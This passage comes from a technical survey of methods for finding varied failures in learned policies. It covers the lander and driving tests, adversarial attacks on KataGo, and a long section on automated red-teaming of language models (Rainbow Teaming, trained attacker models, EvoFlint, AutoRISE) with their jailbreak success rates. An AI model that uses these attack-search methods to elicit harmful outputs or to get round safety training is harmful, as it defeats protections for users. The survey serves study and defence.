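2. Choose parents by dominance, combine and mutate them, and score the offspring with the surrogate. The mutation favours the parameters that affect the surrogate's estimate most.
3. Keep the best 50 of the old and new scenarios, and repeat for up to 50 generations. Stop early if the front has hardly improved in the last ten.
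4. Add one scenario from the front to the archive, either the knee point or the likeliest failure, and start again.

Only after the archive is complete does the real policy run on it.

### What INDAGO-Nexus found

Bartlett, Liem and Panichella tested a parking policy, a walking policy for a humanoid robot, and a driving policy that has to stay on a track. They ran each tool 50 times per policy and counted distinct failures by clustering the traces of the failing runs. The table gives medians, with interquartile ranges in brackets. The paper doesn't give a unit for the times.

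| Policy | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Time to first failure, INDAGO-Nexus | Time to first failure, INDAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 (2.75) | 5 (2.00) | 123.27 (27.51) | 150.53 (0.03) |
| Humanoid | 1 (1.00) | 1 (1.00) | 96.06 (29.95) | 150.50 (0.01) |
| Driving | 5.5 (6.00) | 3 (3.00) | 1,072.26 (43.36) | 3,251.97 (0.35) |

The result is clearest on Parking, where INDAGO-Nexus found fewer failures than INDAGO (10 against 14.5) but more kinds of failure. The failing scenarios in a typical INDAGO run were so alike that they formed a single cluster. On Humanoid, both tools found only one or two failures, so neither could find many kinds.

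In driving, the median number of failure types rose from 3 to 5.5, but the interquartile range was larger than the median, so a single run of the tool could find far fewer types, or more. Part of this spread may come from the clustering, which chooses the number of clusters from the data each time.

The benefit of the knee point also depends on the task. In Parking, selecting the likeliest failure instead lowered the median from 7 to 4, which is fewer than INDAGO found. In driving, the same change raised it slightly, from 5.5 to 6, although the first failure took more than twice as long to find. The driving results therefore don't fit the paper's claim that the knee point gives more diverse failures in all three tasks.

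The time savings of 18% to 67% also look doubtful. INDAGO's times hardly vary, but a search that relies on chance should find its first failure early in some runs and late in others. The times may mostly measure a fixed stage, such as generating all the scenarios before running any.

Xu and colleagues later retested INDAGO-Nexus on Parking with a budget of 50 runs. It found an average of 5.7 failures that were not in the training log, compared with 0.5 for random testing. INDAGO's genetic search found 5.4 with one classifier and 11.2 with ten classifiers averaged together. So the second objective doesn't seem to reduce the number of new failures found, but averaging several surrogates may increase it.

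### Failures missing from the log

A surrogate can predict only failures that resemble those in its training data. If the landing log contains no failures near C, the surrogate may estimate a probability of 0.02 there instead of 0.30. The corner of the map then dominates C, and INDAGO-Nexus discards C. The second objective can't prevent this, because it rewards distance whether or not the policy fails.

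Xu and colleagues measured the problem by training INDAGO's classifier on some parking slots and testing it on others. Given one failing and one passing scenario from the new slots, the classifier scored the failing one higher only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. On the slots used in training, the figure was 68%.

The log can also be out of date, because the policy kept learning after most entries were logged. When Xu and colleagues reran recorded scenarios with the final parking policy, about 60% of the old failures passed. Some of the changes are due to chance, since outcomes can vary between runs and they reran each scenario only once. Biagiola and Tonella had already studied how INDAGO performs when the failed scenarios it starts from no longer fail.

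If the policy still fails in the old failure scenarios, a search that starts from them may just return them. On the driving task, a genetic search by Xu and colleagues found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies from the log. The other 3.8 covered about one kind of behaviour. Using the same surrogate to pick from a pool of new random scenarios gave 12.2 new failures covering about five kinds. The genetic search had less of a problem with copies when the surrogate was less accurate, possibly because the surrogate's errors led it away from the old failures.

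Xu and colleagues' own surrogate, DreamTest, learns from every step in the training log. It predicts a whole run by repeatedly predicting the policy's next action and the state that follows. At each step it also estimates *d*, the probability that the run ends there if it gets that far, and *y*, the probability that such an ending is a failure. The score is the sum of *y* over all steps, weighted by the overall probability that the run ends at each step. For example, if *d* is 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in three successive steps, the run ends at those steps with probabilities 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If *y* is 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.02 + 0.405 + 0.18 = 0.605. DreamTest averages this score over several predicted runs.

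With ten such models and 50 real runs, the best searches found 14.5 new failures in Parking, 21.5 on Humanoid and 12.2 in driving, compared with 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8 for the best searches with older surrogates. The Humanoid difference could be due to chance. In driving, most of the accuracy came from predicting the whole run. On Humanoid, predicting the whole run made almost no difference to accuracy, probably because the robot's starting pose largely determines whether it falls.

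DreamTest also gets worse on unfamiliar parking slots, where it ranks a failing scenario above a passing one 63% of the time, down from 82%. But an imagined run would provide a rough descriptor before the policy is tested, so a search could select candidates that seem to fail in different ways. Xu and colleagues haven't tried this, though they plan to work on searching for novelty.

Testers can keep some runs for scenarios that the surrogate hasn't chosen. These runs are likely to reveal a common failure that the surrogate misses, but not a rare one. Ten random runs on the landing map have only a 2% chance of hitting C.

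### The curiosity reward

Novelty search stores old descriptors and measures the distance to them. A neural network can instead learn which situations the search has already seen. He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, use this idea in a tool called CureFuzz. It has two networks with the same structure. The target network *T* has random weights that never change, and the predictor *P* learns to reproduce the target's output. For a state *s*, the prediction error is

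*E*(*s*) = ‖*T*(*s*) − *P*(*s*)‖².

The predictor's error shrinks on states it has trained on often, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state, even though the target's output has no meaning. A scenario's curiosity reward is the average error over all the states in its run. After each run, the predictor trains on those states, so later runs that are similar get a lower reward.

Suppose the error has fallen to 0.05 for a gentle descent but is still 0.85 for a craft that spins. A run with three gentle states and one spinning state has a reward of (3 × 0.05 + 0.85) / 4 = 0.25. A run with 99 gentle states and one spinning state has a reward of only 0.058, barely above the 0.05 for a run with no spin. Averaging can therefore hide a brief failure in a long run. Using the largest error in the run would avoid this, but then a single odd state could dominate the search.

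CureFuzz mutates scenarios more often if they have high curiosity or seem likely to lead to new scenarios or crashes. The tester doesn't have to write a descriptor, which is useful for something as complex as a traffic scene. But the error shows only that a state is unfamiliar, not in what way, so the tester still has to group the failures afterwards. Training the networks also takes time that could go to more runs, and the comparison in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* reflects this.

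### Diffusion models

A diffusion model can learn what ordinary scenarios look like and produce new ones. During training, it mixes each scenario *x* with random noise *ε*:

*x*′ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *ε*,

where *a* sets how much of the scenario remains. A network sees *x*′ and learns to estimate *ε*. If the wind is 0.7, *a* is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5, then *x*′ = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.86. A network that estimates the noise correctly can recover (0.86 − 0.6 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 0.7. To generate a scenario, the model starts with pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps.

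Li and colleagues test policies with such a model. According to *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, they first train the model on normal runs and then fine-tune it with a reward for runs that end in a new state.

The first stage should help keep scenarios valid. Randomly mutating the positions of dozens of cars can easily put two in the same place, but a model trained only on real traffic will rarely do so. Fine-tuning may weaken this advantage because it moves the generator away from ordinary scenarios. The reward also has the same limits as a final-state descriptor, so a generator that has already produced hard landings from late braking gets little reward for finding hard landings caused by swinging.

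### Sampling in proportion to severity

Fine-tuning a generator to maximise severity brings back the original problem, because the generator can do best by producing the top of A every time. A different goal is to produce each scenario *x* with a probability proportional to its severity:

*p*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) / *Z*,

where *f* is the severity and *Z* is the sum of the severities of all scenarios. If the only scenarios were the tops of the three landing peaks, with severities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, *Z* would be 2.5. The generator would produce A 40% of the time, B 36% and C 24%.

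On the full map, a peak's width matters as well as its height. Summing the severity over each whole slope gives the following shares.

| Peak | Share if only the tops exist | Share on the full map | Share of all samples that fail on this peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 51% | 26% |
| B | 36% | 38% | 16% |
| C | 24% | 11% | 0.8% |

All three peaks now appear, and 20 samples have about a 90% chance of including at least one from the slope of C. But most samples from C are low on the slope, where the policy passes. Only about one sample in 120 is a failure at C, compared with one in 510 in random testing, which is still too rare for a budget of 50 runs. A short climb from each sample would help, since climbing from anywhere on the slope of C leads to its top.

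Testers can get fewer harmless samples by raising the severity to a power. With *f*⁴ instead of *f*, the shares become about 63%, 34% and 3%. The sampler spends more time near the tops but samples C less often. As the power grows, the result approaches ordinary maximisation.

Two methods are commonly used to sample like this. One is the Metropolis algorithm, which needs no training. It makes a small random change to the current scenario and accepts the change with probability *f*(new)/*f*(old), or always if the new scenario is more severe. On the landing map, however, severity is zero between the peaks, so a chain of small steps that starts on A can never reach B. Testers would need many starting points or occasional large jumps.

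A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to build a scenario in steps, such as choosing the wind and then the speed. Training adjusts the probability of each choice until the network generates complete scenarios in proportion to their severity. This lets it generate scenarios from different peaks without passing through the safe scenarios between them. But it must encounter C during training before it can learn to generate C, and each scenario it tries requires a run of the policy or a surrogate's estimate.

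### Opponents that react

In games and traffic, the dangerous move often depends on what the policy has just done. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular policy fail. The tester freezes the policy under test and trains the opponent by having it play against that policy many times. The opponent can succeed without being good at the task, as long as it finds something the policy handles badly.

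Training several attackers this way often produces several versions of the same attack. To keep them apart, the tester can reward each attacker for visiting states that the others don't. Let *ρ*ᵢ(*s*) be the share of time that attacker *i* spends in state *s*. Its distance from the nearest other attacker is

*D*ᵢ = min over *j* of ½ Σₛ |*ρ*ᵢ(*s*) − *ρ*ⱼ(*s*)|.

Suppose two attackers drive cars against a driving policy. One spends 80% of its time beside the policy's car and 20% ahead of it, and the other spends 10% beside and 90% ahead. The distance between these two distributions is ½ (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7.

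With this reward alone, an attacker could park in a side street, where it would be very different from the others and completely harmless. So the tester also sets a floor *w* on its success rate *W*, and trains the attacker to maximise

*D*ᵢ + *λ*(*W*ᵢ − *w*).

The weight *λ* changes by *w* − *W*ᵢ after each round, but never falls below zero. If the floor and *λ* are both 0.5 and the attacker wins 20% of its games, *λ* rises to 0.8 and winning counts for more. If the attacker then wins 70%, *λ* drops to 0.6, which gives more relative weight to being different.

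The floor determines which weaknesses can appear. At 0.9 the population will contain only reliable attacks, and at 0.1 it may fill up with attackers that win mostly by luck. A large distance between two attackers also doesn't guarantee that they expose different failures. One could make a driving policy brake late on a motorway, and the other could do the same in a car park. Both would count because they have almost no states in common, even though they use the same trick.

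### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, trained opponents can be very effective, and their attacks are often similar. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker could query the frozen KataGo network for its reply to a move, but couldn't see its weights. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attacker won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

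The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's own groups. KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe, and the attacker captures it. One member of the team learned this cyclic attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. These losses are avoidable, since a human amateur would not make the mistake.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The new versions beat the original attacker, but *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the same attacker could defeat them again after a little more training. An earlier trick, which exploited the way KataGo passed its turn, had been much easier to fix by hand.

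Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences, training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use, in case the weakness came from that type of network.

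The table shows some of the results. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and 64 visits are enough for its strongest versions to play at a superhuman level.

| Defended program | Starting point of the attacker | Attacker's win rate | Visits | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Later cyclic attacker | 65% | 4,096 | Cyclic |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early version of the original | 91% | 512 | Gift |
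| KataGo, May 2024 | Later cyclic attacker | 56% | 65,536 | Cyclic |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from the previous round | 42% | 65,536 | Cyclic |
| After nine rounds | Early version of the original | 81% | 512 | Cyclic |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic attacker | 78% | 65,536 | Cyclic |

The defences made attacks harder. The first attacker in the table wins only 27% of games at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. The fifth wins 4% at 4,096 visits. But every defended program still lost regularly to an attacker it hadn't trained against. The gift attacker used 6% as much computing power as its victim's training, and the fifth attacker used less than 5%.

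Six successful attackers thus found two kinds of attack. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids that. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack by starting from a version of the attacker that hadn't yet learned the cyclic attack. This is like restarting an optimiser from a new point, and it worked in one of the two cases shown here. None of the attackers received a reward for being different from the others.

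Whether the five cyclic attacks are one failure mode depends on the definition. A human would see the same mistake in all five, with small differences in the shape of the ring and the stones inside it. But if two failures share a cause only when the same repair removes both, the attacks are at least partly separate. After nine rounds, the program beat every earlier attacker but still lost to a new version of the same attack. It seems to have learned to handle particular shapes rather than rings in general.

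For the same reason, testing a repaired policy only against old attacks is weak evidence of its robustness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network combining convolutional and transformer components on 24 recorded games with cyclic positions. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still vulnerable. Since the games were recorded against KataGo, an attacker trained against the new network might well do better.

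The same problem appears outside games. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, on six defended policies. It selects the strongest 5% (about 22 attackers) against each policy. These groups overlap little, so testers need to retune their attackers for every policy, including a repaired version of one they have already tested.

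However, retraining attackers takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round contest, the attackers used 18 times as much as the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID as a fast alternative that needs no training, but the estimate for all of its searches is close to the 1,401 GPU-days used by the fifth attacker in the table, though on different hardware. MADRID returned thousands of positions for people to sort through, while the Go team got one attack that works from the start of a normal game.

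## Finding varied adversarial prompts for language models

When the policy under test is a language model, the scenario is a prompt or a whole conversation. Red-teaming a language model means looking for prompts that get it to produce harmful answers. Grids, archives and trained attackers also work on text, but the search needs different ways to mutate scenarios, score severity and describe what it finds.

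### Mutation, judges and labels

A small random change to a wind speed gives another valid wind speed, but random changes to the letters of a prompt mostly give nonsense. Testers therefore use a second language model, called the mutator, to rewrite the prompt, for instance by moving it to another topic.

A judge, usually a third model, rates severity based on the answer from the model under test (the target). Some judges estimate the probability that an answer is unsafe, and others compare two answers and pick the more harmful one.

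The usual summary is the attack success rate, which has several definitions. It can be the share of prompts that get an unsafe answer, or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. The second rate rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the rate is 30% with one attempt, 76% with four and 94% with eight.

The descriptor is either a label from a fixed list or an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Labels are easy to read, but they cover only the kinds of attack the tester thought of. Shelar and Desell used embeddings to group prompts into species. This method doesn't require labels chosen in advance, but embeddings are as hard to interpret as other learned descriptors.

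### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, were the first to use quality-diversity search for this purpose, taking MADRID as their inspiration. Their grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud or self-harm, and ten attack styles, such as role play or slang. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick a prompt at random from the archive. Separately, pick the cell that the new prompt should fill, with a preference for cells whose current prompt is weak.
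2. Have the mutator rewrite the prompt for the new cell's risk category, and then rewrite the result for its attack style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to that of its parent.
4. Send it to the target.
5. Show the judge the answers to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt. If the judge finds the new answer more harmful, the new prompt takes the cell.

Llama 2 70B served as both mutator and judge. The judge compared each pair of answers several times, in both orders, because such models tend to favour an answer for its position. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores partly because a score has a maximum, and once a prompt reaches it, the search can't detect a better one.

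Unlike MAP-Elites, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before the prompt exists, so it needs no classifier and can direct its effort to weak cells.

The targets were small models that are now well out of date. After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, as judged by GPT-4. A version that wrote new prompts from scratch did worse on Llama 2, as did a version that mutated prompts only within their own cell. The second result suggests that a prompt from one category is a useful starting point for another.

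Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt for one given request. On 100 harmful requests from a benchmark, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 41 with 1,000 prompts, and PAIR succeeded on 11 with 2,000 prompts and the same mutator. These successes were judged by Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe answers. When the benchmark's own classifier was the judge, Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 7 requests and PAIR on 1.

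A full archive doesn't guarantee variety. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the similarity filter in step 3, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Their self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the prompts in a set share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Without the filter, the search reused highly effective prompts in many cells with small changes. The filter discards about 24% of new prompts, which seems a small loss for the variety it preserves.

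The method also works for failures other than harmful answers. In one experiment, it searched for trivia questions that a small model gets wrong, with cells defined by topic, question word and length. A question counted as a success only if a larger model gave a better answer. The larger model showed that a better answer was possible, as the stand-ins do in MADRID.

One run takes about 14,000 calls to language models, each handling a batch of prompts, and typically took two days on a large cluster.

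### Fine-tuning on the prompts found

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts to make Llama 2-chat 7B more robust. They built 15 archives of 100 prompts each against the model and had a larger model write safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of them. After they fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B on these refusals, the success rate of the 300 prompts in the other three archives fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. The model's scores on general knowledge and arithmetic tests fell by less than one percentage point.

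But when they reran the whole search on the repaired model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. The 300 held-out prompts came from the same search against the same model, so they mainly tested whether it had learned to refuse prompts of that kind. A new search can adapt to the repair, as the new attackers did with KataGo. The repair still helped, since 39% is far below 92%, and PAIR's success rate fell from 14% to zero. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds to help more but didn't try them. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Rainbow Teaming also helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

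### How a trained attacker narrows

The mutator in Rainbow Teaming never learns. Testers can instead train an attacker by trial and error to write successful prompts. The usual aim is to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* · KL(attacker, original model),

where *r* is the judge's score for the target's answer *y* to prompt *x*. The KL term measures how far the attacker has moved from the language model it started as. Without it, the attacker could settle on one prompt, as any generator trained only for severity can. A large *λ* keeps the prompts varied, but it does so by pulling them back towards ordinary text, which rarely works as an attack.

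Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the narrowing. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini, which was also learning to refuse. For each harmful request, the attacker writes 16 prompts, and each earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each prompt more or less likely according to its advantage,

(reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

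If four of the 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. These values are the same whether the four successes use four different tricks or only one. If three of them use the same trick, that trick gets three quarters of the positive reinforcement, so the attacker will use it more often next time.

Tava measured the average embedding distance between the attacker's prompts for the same request, as a ratio to the untrained attacker's average. After 24 updates, the ratio had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs, while the success rate of first attempts against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, the prompts first became more varied, with ratios of up to 1.41 and 1.66 in the first two updates, so an early check would have missed the later narrowing.

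This is a substantial loss of variety, though far from a collapse onto one prompt. The test set had only 26 requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, so the confidence intervals are somewhat too narrow. Every run rewarded only success, so the experiment doesn't show how much a diversity reward would have helped.

Hong and colleagues (2024) added a novelty reward, which is higher when a prompt's wording and embedding differ more from those of earlier prompts. Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the attacker as a GFlowNet, so that it samples prompts with probability proportional to their reward. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that prompts with different wording or embeddings may still use the same style of attack. An attacker could earn a novelty reward by applying one trick to many topics.

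### Training attackers for different styles

Wang and colleagues instead tell the attacker which kind of prompt to write and reward it for doing so. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. If *c* is the requested category and *s* the requested style, the reward is the average over the target's answers of

*p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) · *p*(*s* | *x*) · *r*(*x*, *y*).

The first two factors are the probabilities that a classifier gives to the requested category and style, and the third is the probability that the answer is unsafe.

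Suppose the attacker has to write a role-play prompt about fraud, and that each prompt it tries has a category probability of 0.9. A prompt in its usual style gets an answer with an unsafe score of 0.9, but the probability that the prompt is role play is only 0.1, so the reward is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.08. A weaker prompt that does use role play, with a style probability of 0.8 and an unsafe score of 0.6, gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.43, so the attacker no longer gains by repeating one successful style.

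The method trains four attackers, each starting from GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It assigns each attacker some of the styles and reassigns the styles every 400 training steps, based on which ones each attacker produces most. The prompts go into a shared archive that keeps many prompts per cell. About half of the training uses new prompts and half uses archived ones, so rare styles stay in the training data.

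The table gives the QD-score for three targets, with coverage in brackets. The maximum QD-score is 154.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| One attacker, rewarded for success | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| GFlowNet attacker | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Fine-tuning by category and style only | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
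| Full method of Wang and colleagues | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

The gain over the GFlowNet comes mostly from filling more cells. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average severity of a filled cell is about 0.69 for the full method and 0.70 for the GFlowNet. The attacker in the fourth row learned to write prompts for a requested category and style only from examples, not by trial and error. It covers at least as many cells as the GFlowNet, so much of the variety seems to come from requesting specific categories and styles. The number of attackers matters less. On Gemma-2-9B, coverage was 96% with two attackers and 98% with four or eight.

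The comparison favours the full method in two ways. The full method trained on the same kind of labels that determine its score, while the baselines that learned by trial and error did not. Rainbow Teaming also started from weaker prompts, because the trained attackers learned from data that PAIR had already improved. Wang and colleagues checked the style labels by having an unrelated model reassign them. All the scores fell, but the full method still led the other trained attackers on every target.

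### Evolving strategies instead of wording

Some work from 2026 evolves the plan behind an attack and leaves the wording to a template or a language model. This should make attacks easier to reuse for other requests.

In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) represents each attack as a few components, including a main strategy and a way of disguising the text. The program mutates these components and builds the prompt from templates. The search filled 36 of the 216 cells in a grid of six strategies, six disguises and six prompt lengths. The target models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old.

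The judge checked each response for certain refusal phrases and scored refusals 0, ambiguous answers 0.4 and compliance 0.8 or more. No strategy scored above 0.4 against Claude, so the search had no better prompts to build on. The cause could be the model's robustness or the coarse scale. Mitra tested no other search methods for comparison and used one vague placeholder request throughout, so the results mainly demonstrate the method.

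Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *EvoFlint*, though these have since had successors too. Each strategy in *EvoFlint* is a plan for a conversation in phases, each with an aim and a maximum number of turns. A language model revises plans after reading the conversations they led to, combines phases from two plans, or invents new plans. Another model then carries out each plan in a conversation of up to ten turns, and GPT-4o judges every answer.

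The two severity scores are the share of trials that succeed and the worst answer in any trial. The second gives some credit when the target partly complies before refusing. The archive has six risk categories with up to 15 plans each. Within a category, plans compete with those whose descriptions have similar embeddings. This method, called novelty search with local competition, keeps a plan if it is unusual or better than its neighbours, and needs no fixed list of styles.

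The test used five generations of search and 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests on which each method succeeded.

| Target | EvoFlint | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.7 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8 | 20.2 |

The averages don't show how much failure rates differ between risk categories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack on chemical and biological topics but failed on 91% of requests about cybercrime. GPT-5.4 failed on 47% of chemical and biological requests and 88% of cybercrime requests. A developer can use the rates for each category to decide which risks to work on first.

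The lead over other methods is harder to interpret, because each method ran with its own default settings rather than an equal number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because a plan that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time. The strongest competitor, X-Teaming, also finished only 94 of the 159 requests on Claude, and the other five competitors ran on a different Qwen model. Qiao and colleagues give examples of varied plans but don't measure how varied the plans are, so the evidence is stronger for effectiveness than for diversity.

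In *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a coding agent rewrites the program that produces the attacks. After each edit, a fixed test returns a score and details of individual attacks, which the agent uses to guide the next edit. The evaluation covered 11 models. On those held out from development, the average success rate was 17.0 percentage points higher than with the strongest baseline. However, the search optimises a single score, and a higher success rate is little evidence that it finds more kinds of failure.

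### Searches that exploit the judge

A search keeps whatever the judge scores highly, including harmless answers misclassified as harmful. Suppose the target refuses every prompt in some cell, but the judge wrongly accepts 2% of the refusals. If the judge's errors are independent and the search tries 200 prompts for that cell, there is a 98% chance that the judge accepts at least one refusal. The search may then mutate the prompt that led to it and produce more answers that cause the same error.

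Samvelyan and colleagues saw this when they replaced the comparisons with Llama Guard's estimated probability that an answer is unsafe. The success rate was higher than with comparisons when measured by Llama Guard, but lower when measured by GPT-4. The archive also stopped changing once the scores were close to 1. Comparisons seem safer, but a judge that consistently picks the wrong kind of answer can still misdirect the search.

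In a separate experiment on cyberattacks, an automatic judge counted all 100 prompts as successful against each of four models, while human experts counted between 80% and 94% as successful. Judging errors may matter more when the target is harder to break. Without a system prompt (standing instructions to the target), the measured success rate against Llama 2 was 92% with GPT-4 as the judge and 95% with Llama Guard. With a system prompt that stressed safety, the rates were 51% and 74%. This 23-point gap between the judges is larger than most of the differences between search methods.

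Wang and colleagues had another model assign the style labels again, but they kept the severity scores from Llama Guard 3, which had provided the reward during training. The check supports their claim about variety but can't show whether the attackers had learned to exploit Llama Guard. Qiao and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o as the judge both during the search and for the final results. Having a different judge re-score the answers would be a better test, though people should still read a sample because two judges may share a weakness.

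### Labels that don't match the prompt

Rainbow Teaming labels each prompt with the risk category and style it requested from the mutator, without checking that the prompt matches them. When asked to rewrite a role-play prompt in slang, the mutator may add a few slang words and keep the role play. The archive will then record a success for slang, although the role play may have caused it. For the final success rate, Llama Guard checks that the answer violates the assigned risk category, but nothing checks the prompt's style.

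Indirect evidence suggests that many labels are wrong. Rainbow Teaming can fill every cell of its own grid, but when Wang and colleagues used classifiers to label its prompts, the prompts covered only 40% to 66% of the cells. Wang and colleagues' larger grid and different set-up may explain part of the gap.

Even accurate style labels can make one failure look like several to a tester. One of Mitra's targets was Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training, and all six strategies got the highest score against it. A model that refuses almost nothing would probably have answered the request without any strategy, so the archive may contain the same failure six times under different labels.

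EvoFlint's labels have a similar problem because the embedding represents the plan's description, not the conversation. Two plans with different descriptions can lead to nearly the same conversation, and the target may fail for the same reason in both. In all these methods, the style descriptor comes from the prompt or the plan, whereas the searches on the lander and the walker used what happened during the run.

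Testers can check a style label by removing the style and running the plain request several times. If the plain request works about as often as the styled one, the style doesn't explain the failure. If it doesn't work, they can try the style on other requests to see whether the weakness is general or limited to one topic.

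## Confirming that failures are avoidable and repeatable

A search produces a list of scenarios in which the policy failed at least once. Some may be impossible for any policy to handle, and in others the policy may have failed only because of bad luck, such as a gust of wind. Testers can check for both in the simulator they used for the search. Checking avoidability first makes sense because repeating an impossible scenario wastes runs.

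### Checking with a second policy

The most direct way to show that a scenario can be solved is to find a policy that solves it. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang and colleagues test a car in a valley, a two-legged walker and a car in the driving simulator CARLA. A CARLA scenario consists of 66 numbers and has too many hidden constraints for anyone to check directly whether the task is possible. For each benchmark, they therefore choose a second policy, trained independently of the tested policy, and count a crash only if the second policy completes the same scenario.

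| Task | Random scenarios failed by the policy under test | Random scenarios failed by the checking policy |
|---|---|---|
| Valley car | 1.1% | 0% |
| Walker | 1.6% | 0% |
| CARLA | 7.2% | 2.5% |

Kang and colleagues call this check conservative. It discards any solvable scenario that both policies fail, and CARLA could have many of these. If the checking policy failed only where the other policy did, the check would discard 35% of the failures (2.5 out of 7.2). If the two policies failed independently, it would discard only 2.5%. The true figure is probably in between, since heavy traffic is hard for both. The zeros also offer limited reassurance, because they come from random scenarios, while a search targets unusual ones.

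The check can also keep failures that the policy had no fair chance of avoiding. If a policy can't see which of two doors is safe, a second policy may pass by guessing right. Random outcomes can cause a similar error. Suppose both policies pass a scenario in half of all runs. With one run each, there is a 25% chance that the first fails and the second passes, and the tester will then wrongly conclude that the first policy is worse. Running both policies several times makes this error much less likely, especially if the simulator can give each the same random conditions, such as gusts of wind.

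For prompts that ask a language model for something harmful, testers can skip this check because the model can always refuse.

### Rewinding a crash

A second policy that drives from the start may never get into the dangerous situation, so its success doesn't show whether the first policy could still have saved itself. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, rewound each crash by two seconds, which they took as the minimum reaction time, and looked for a way out from there. They tested a simple rule-based driving planner in two intersection scenes. After each crash they tried two things:

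1. They searched for better values of the planner's three parameters, with 100 tries per crash. The parameters affect how hard the car brakes and how wide an area it watches.
2. If that didn't help, they let a cautious policy take over. At each step it considers 30 random actions and picks the one with the lowest estimated risk of a crash.

The other cars kept reacting during these reruns instead of repeating their recorded movements. The table shows results for other drivers who all behaved similarly to one another and for a more varied set, with 15,000 runs per row.

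| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoided with new parameters | Avoided only by the cautious policy | No way out found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Oncoming car turns | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing traffic | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing traffic | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

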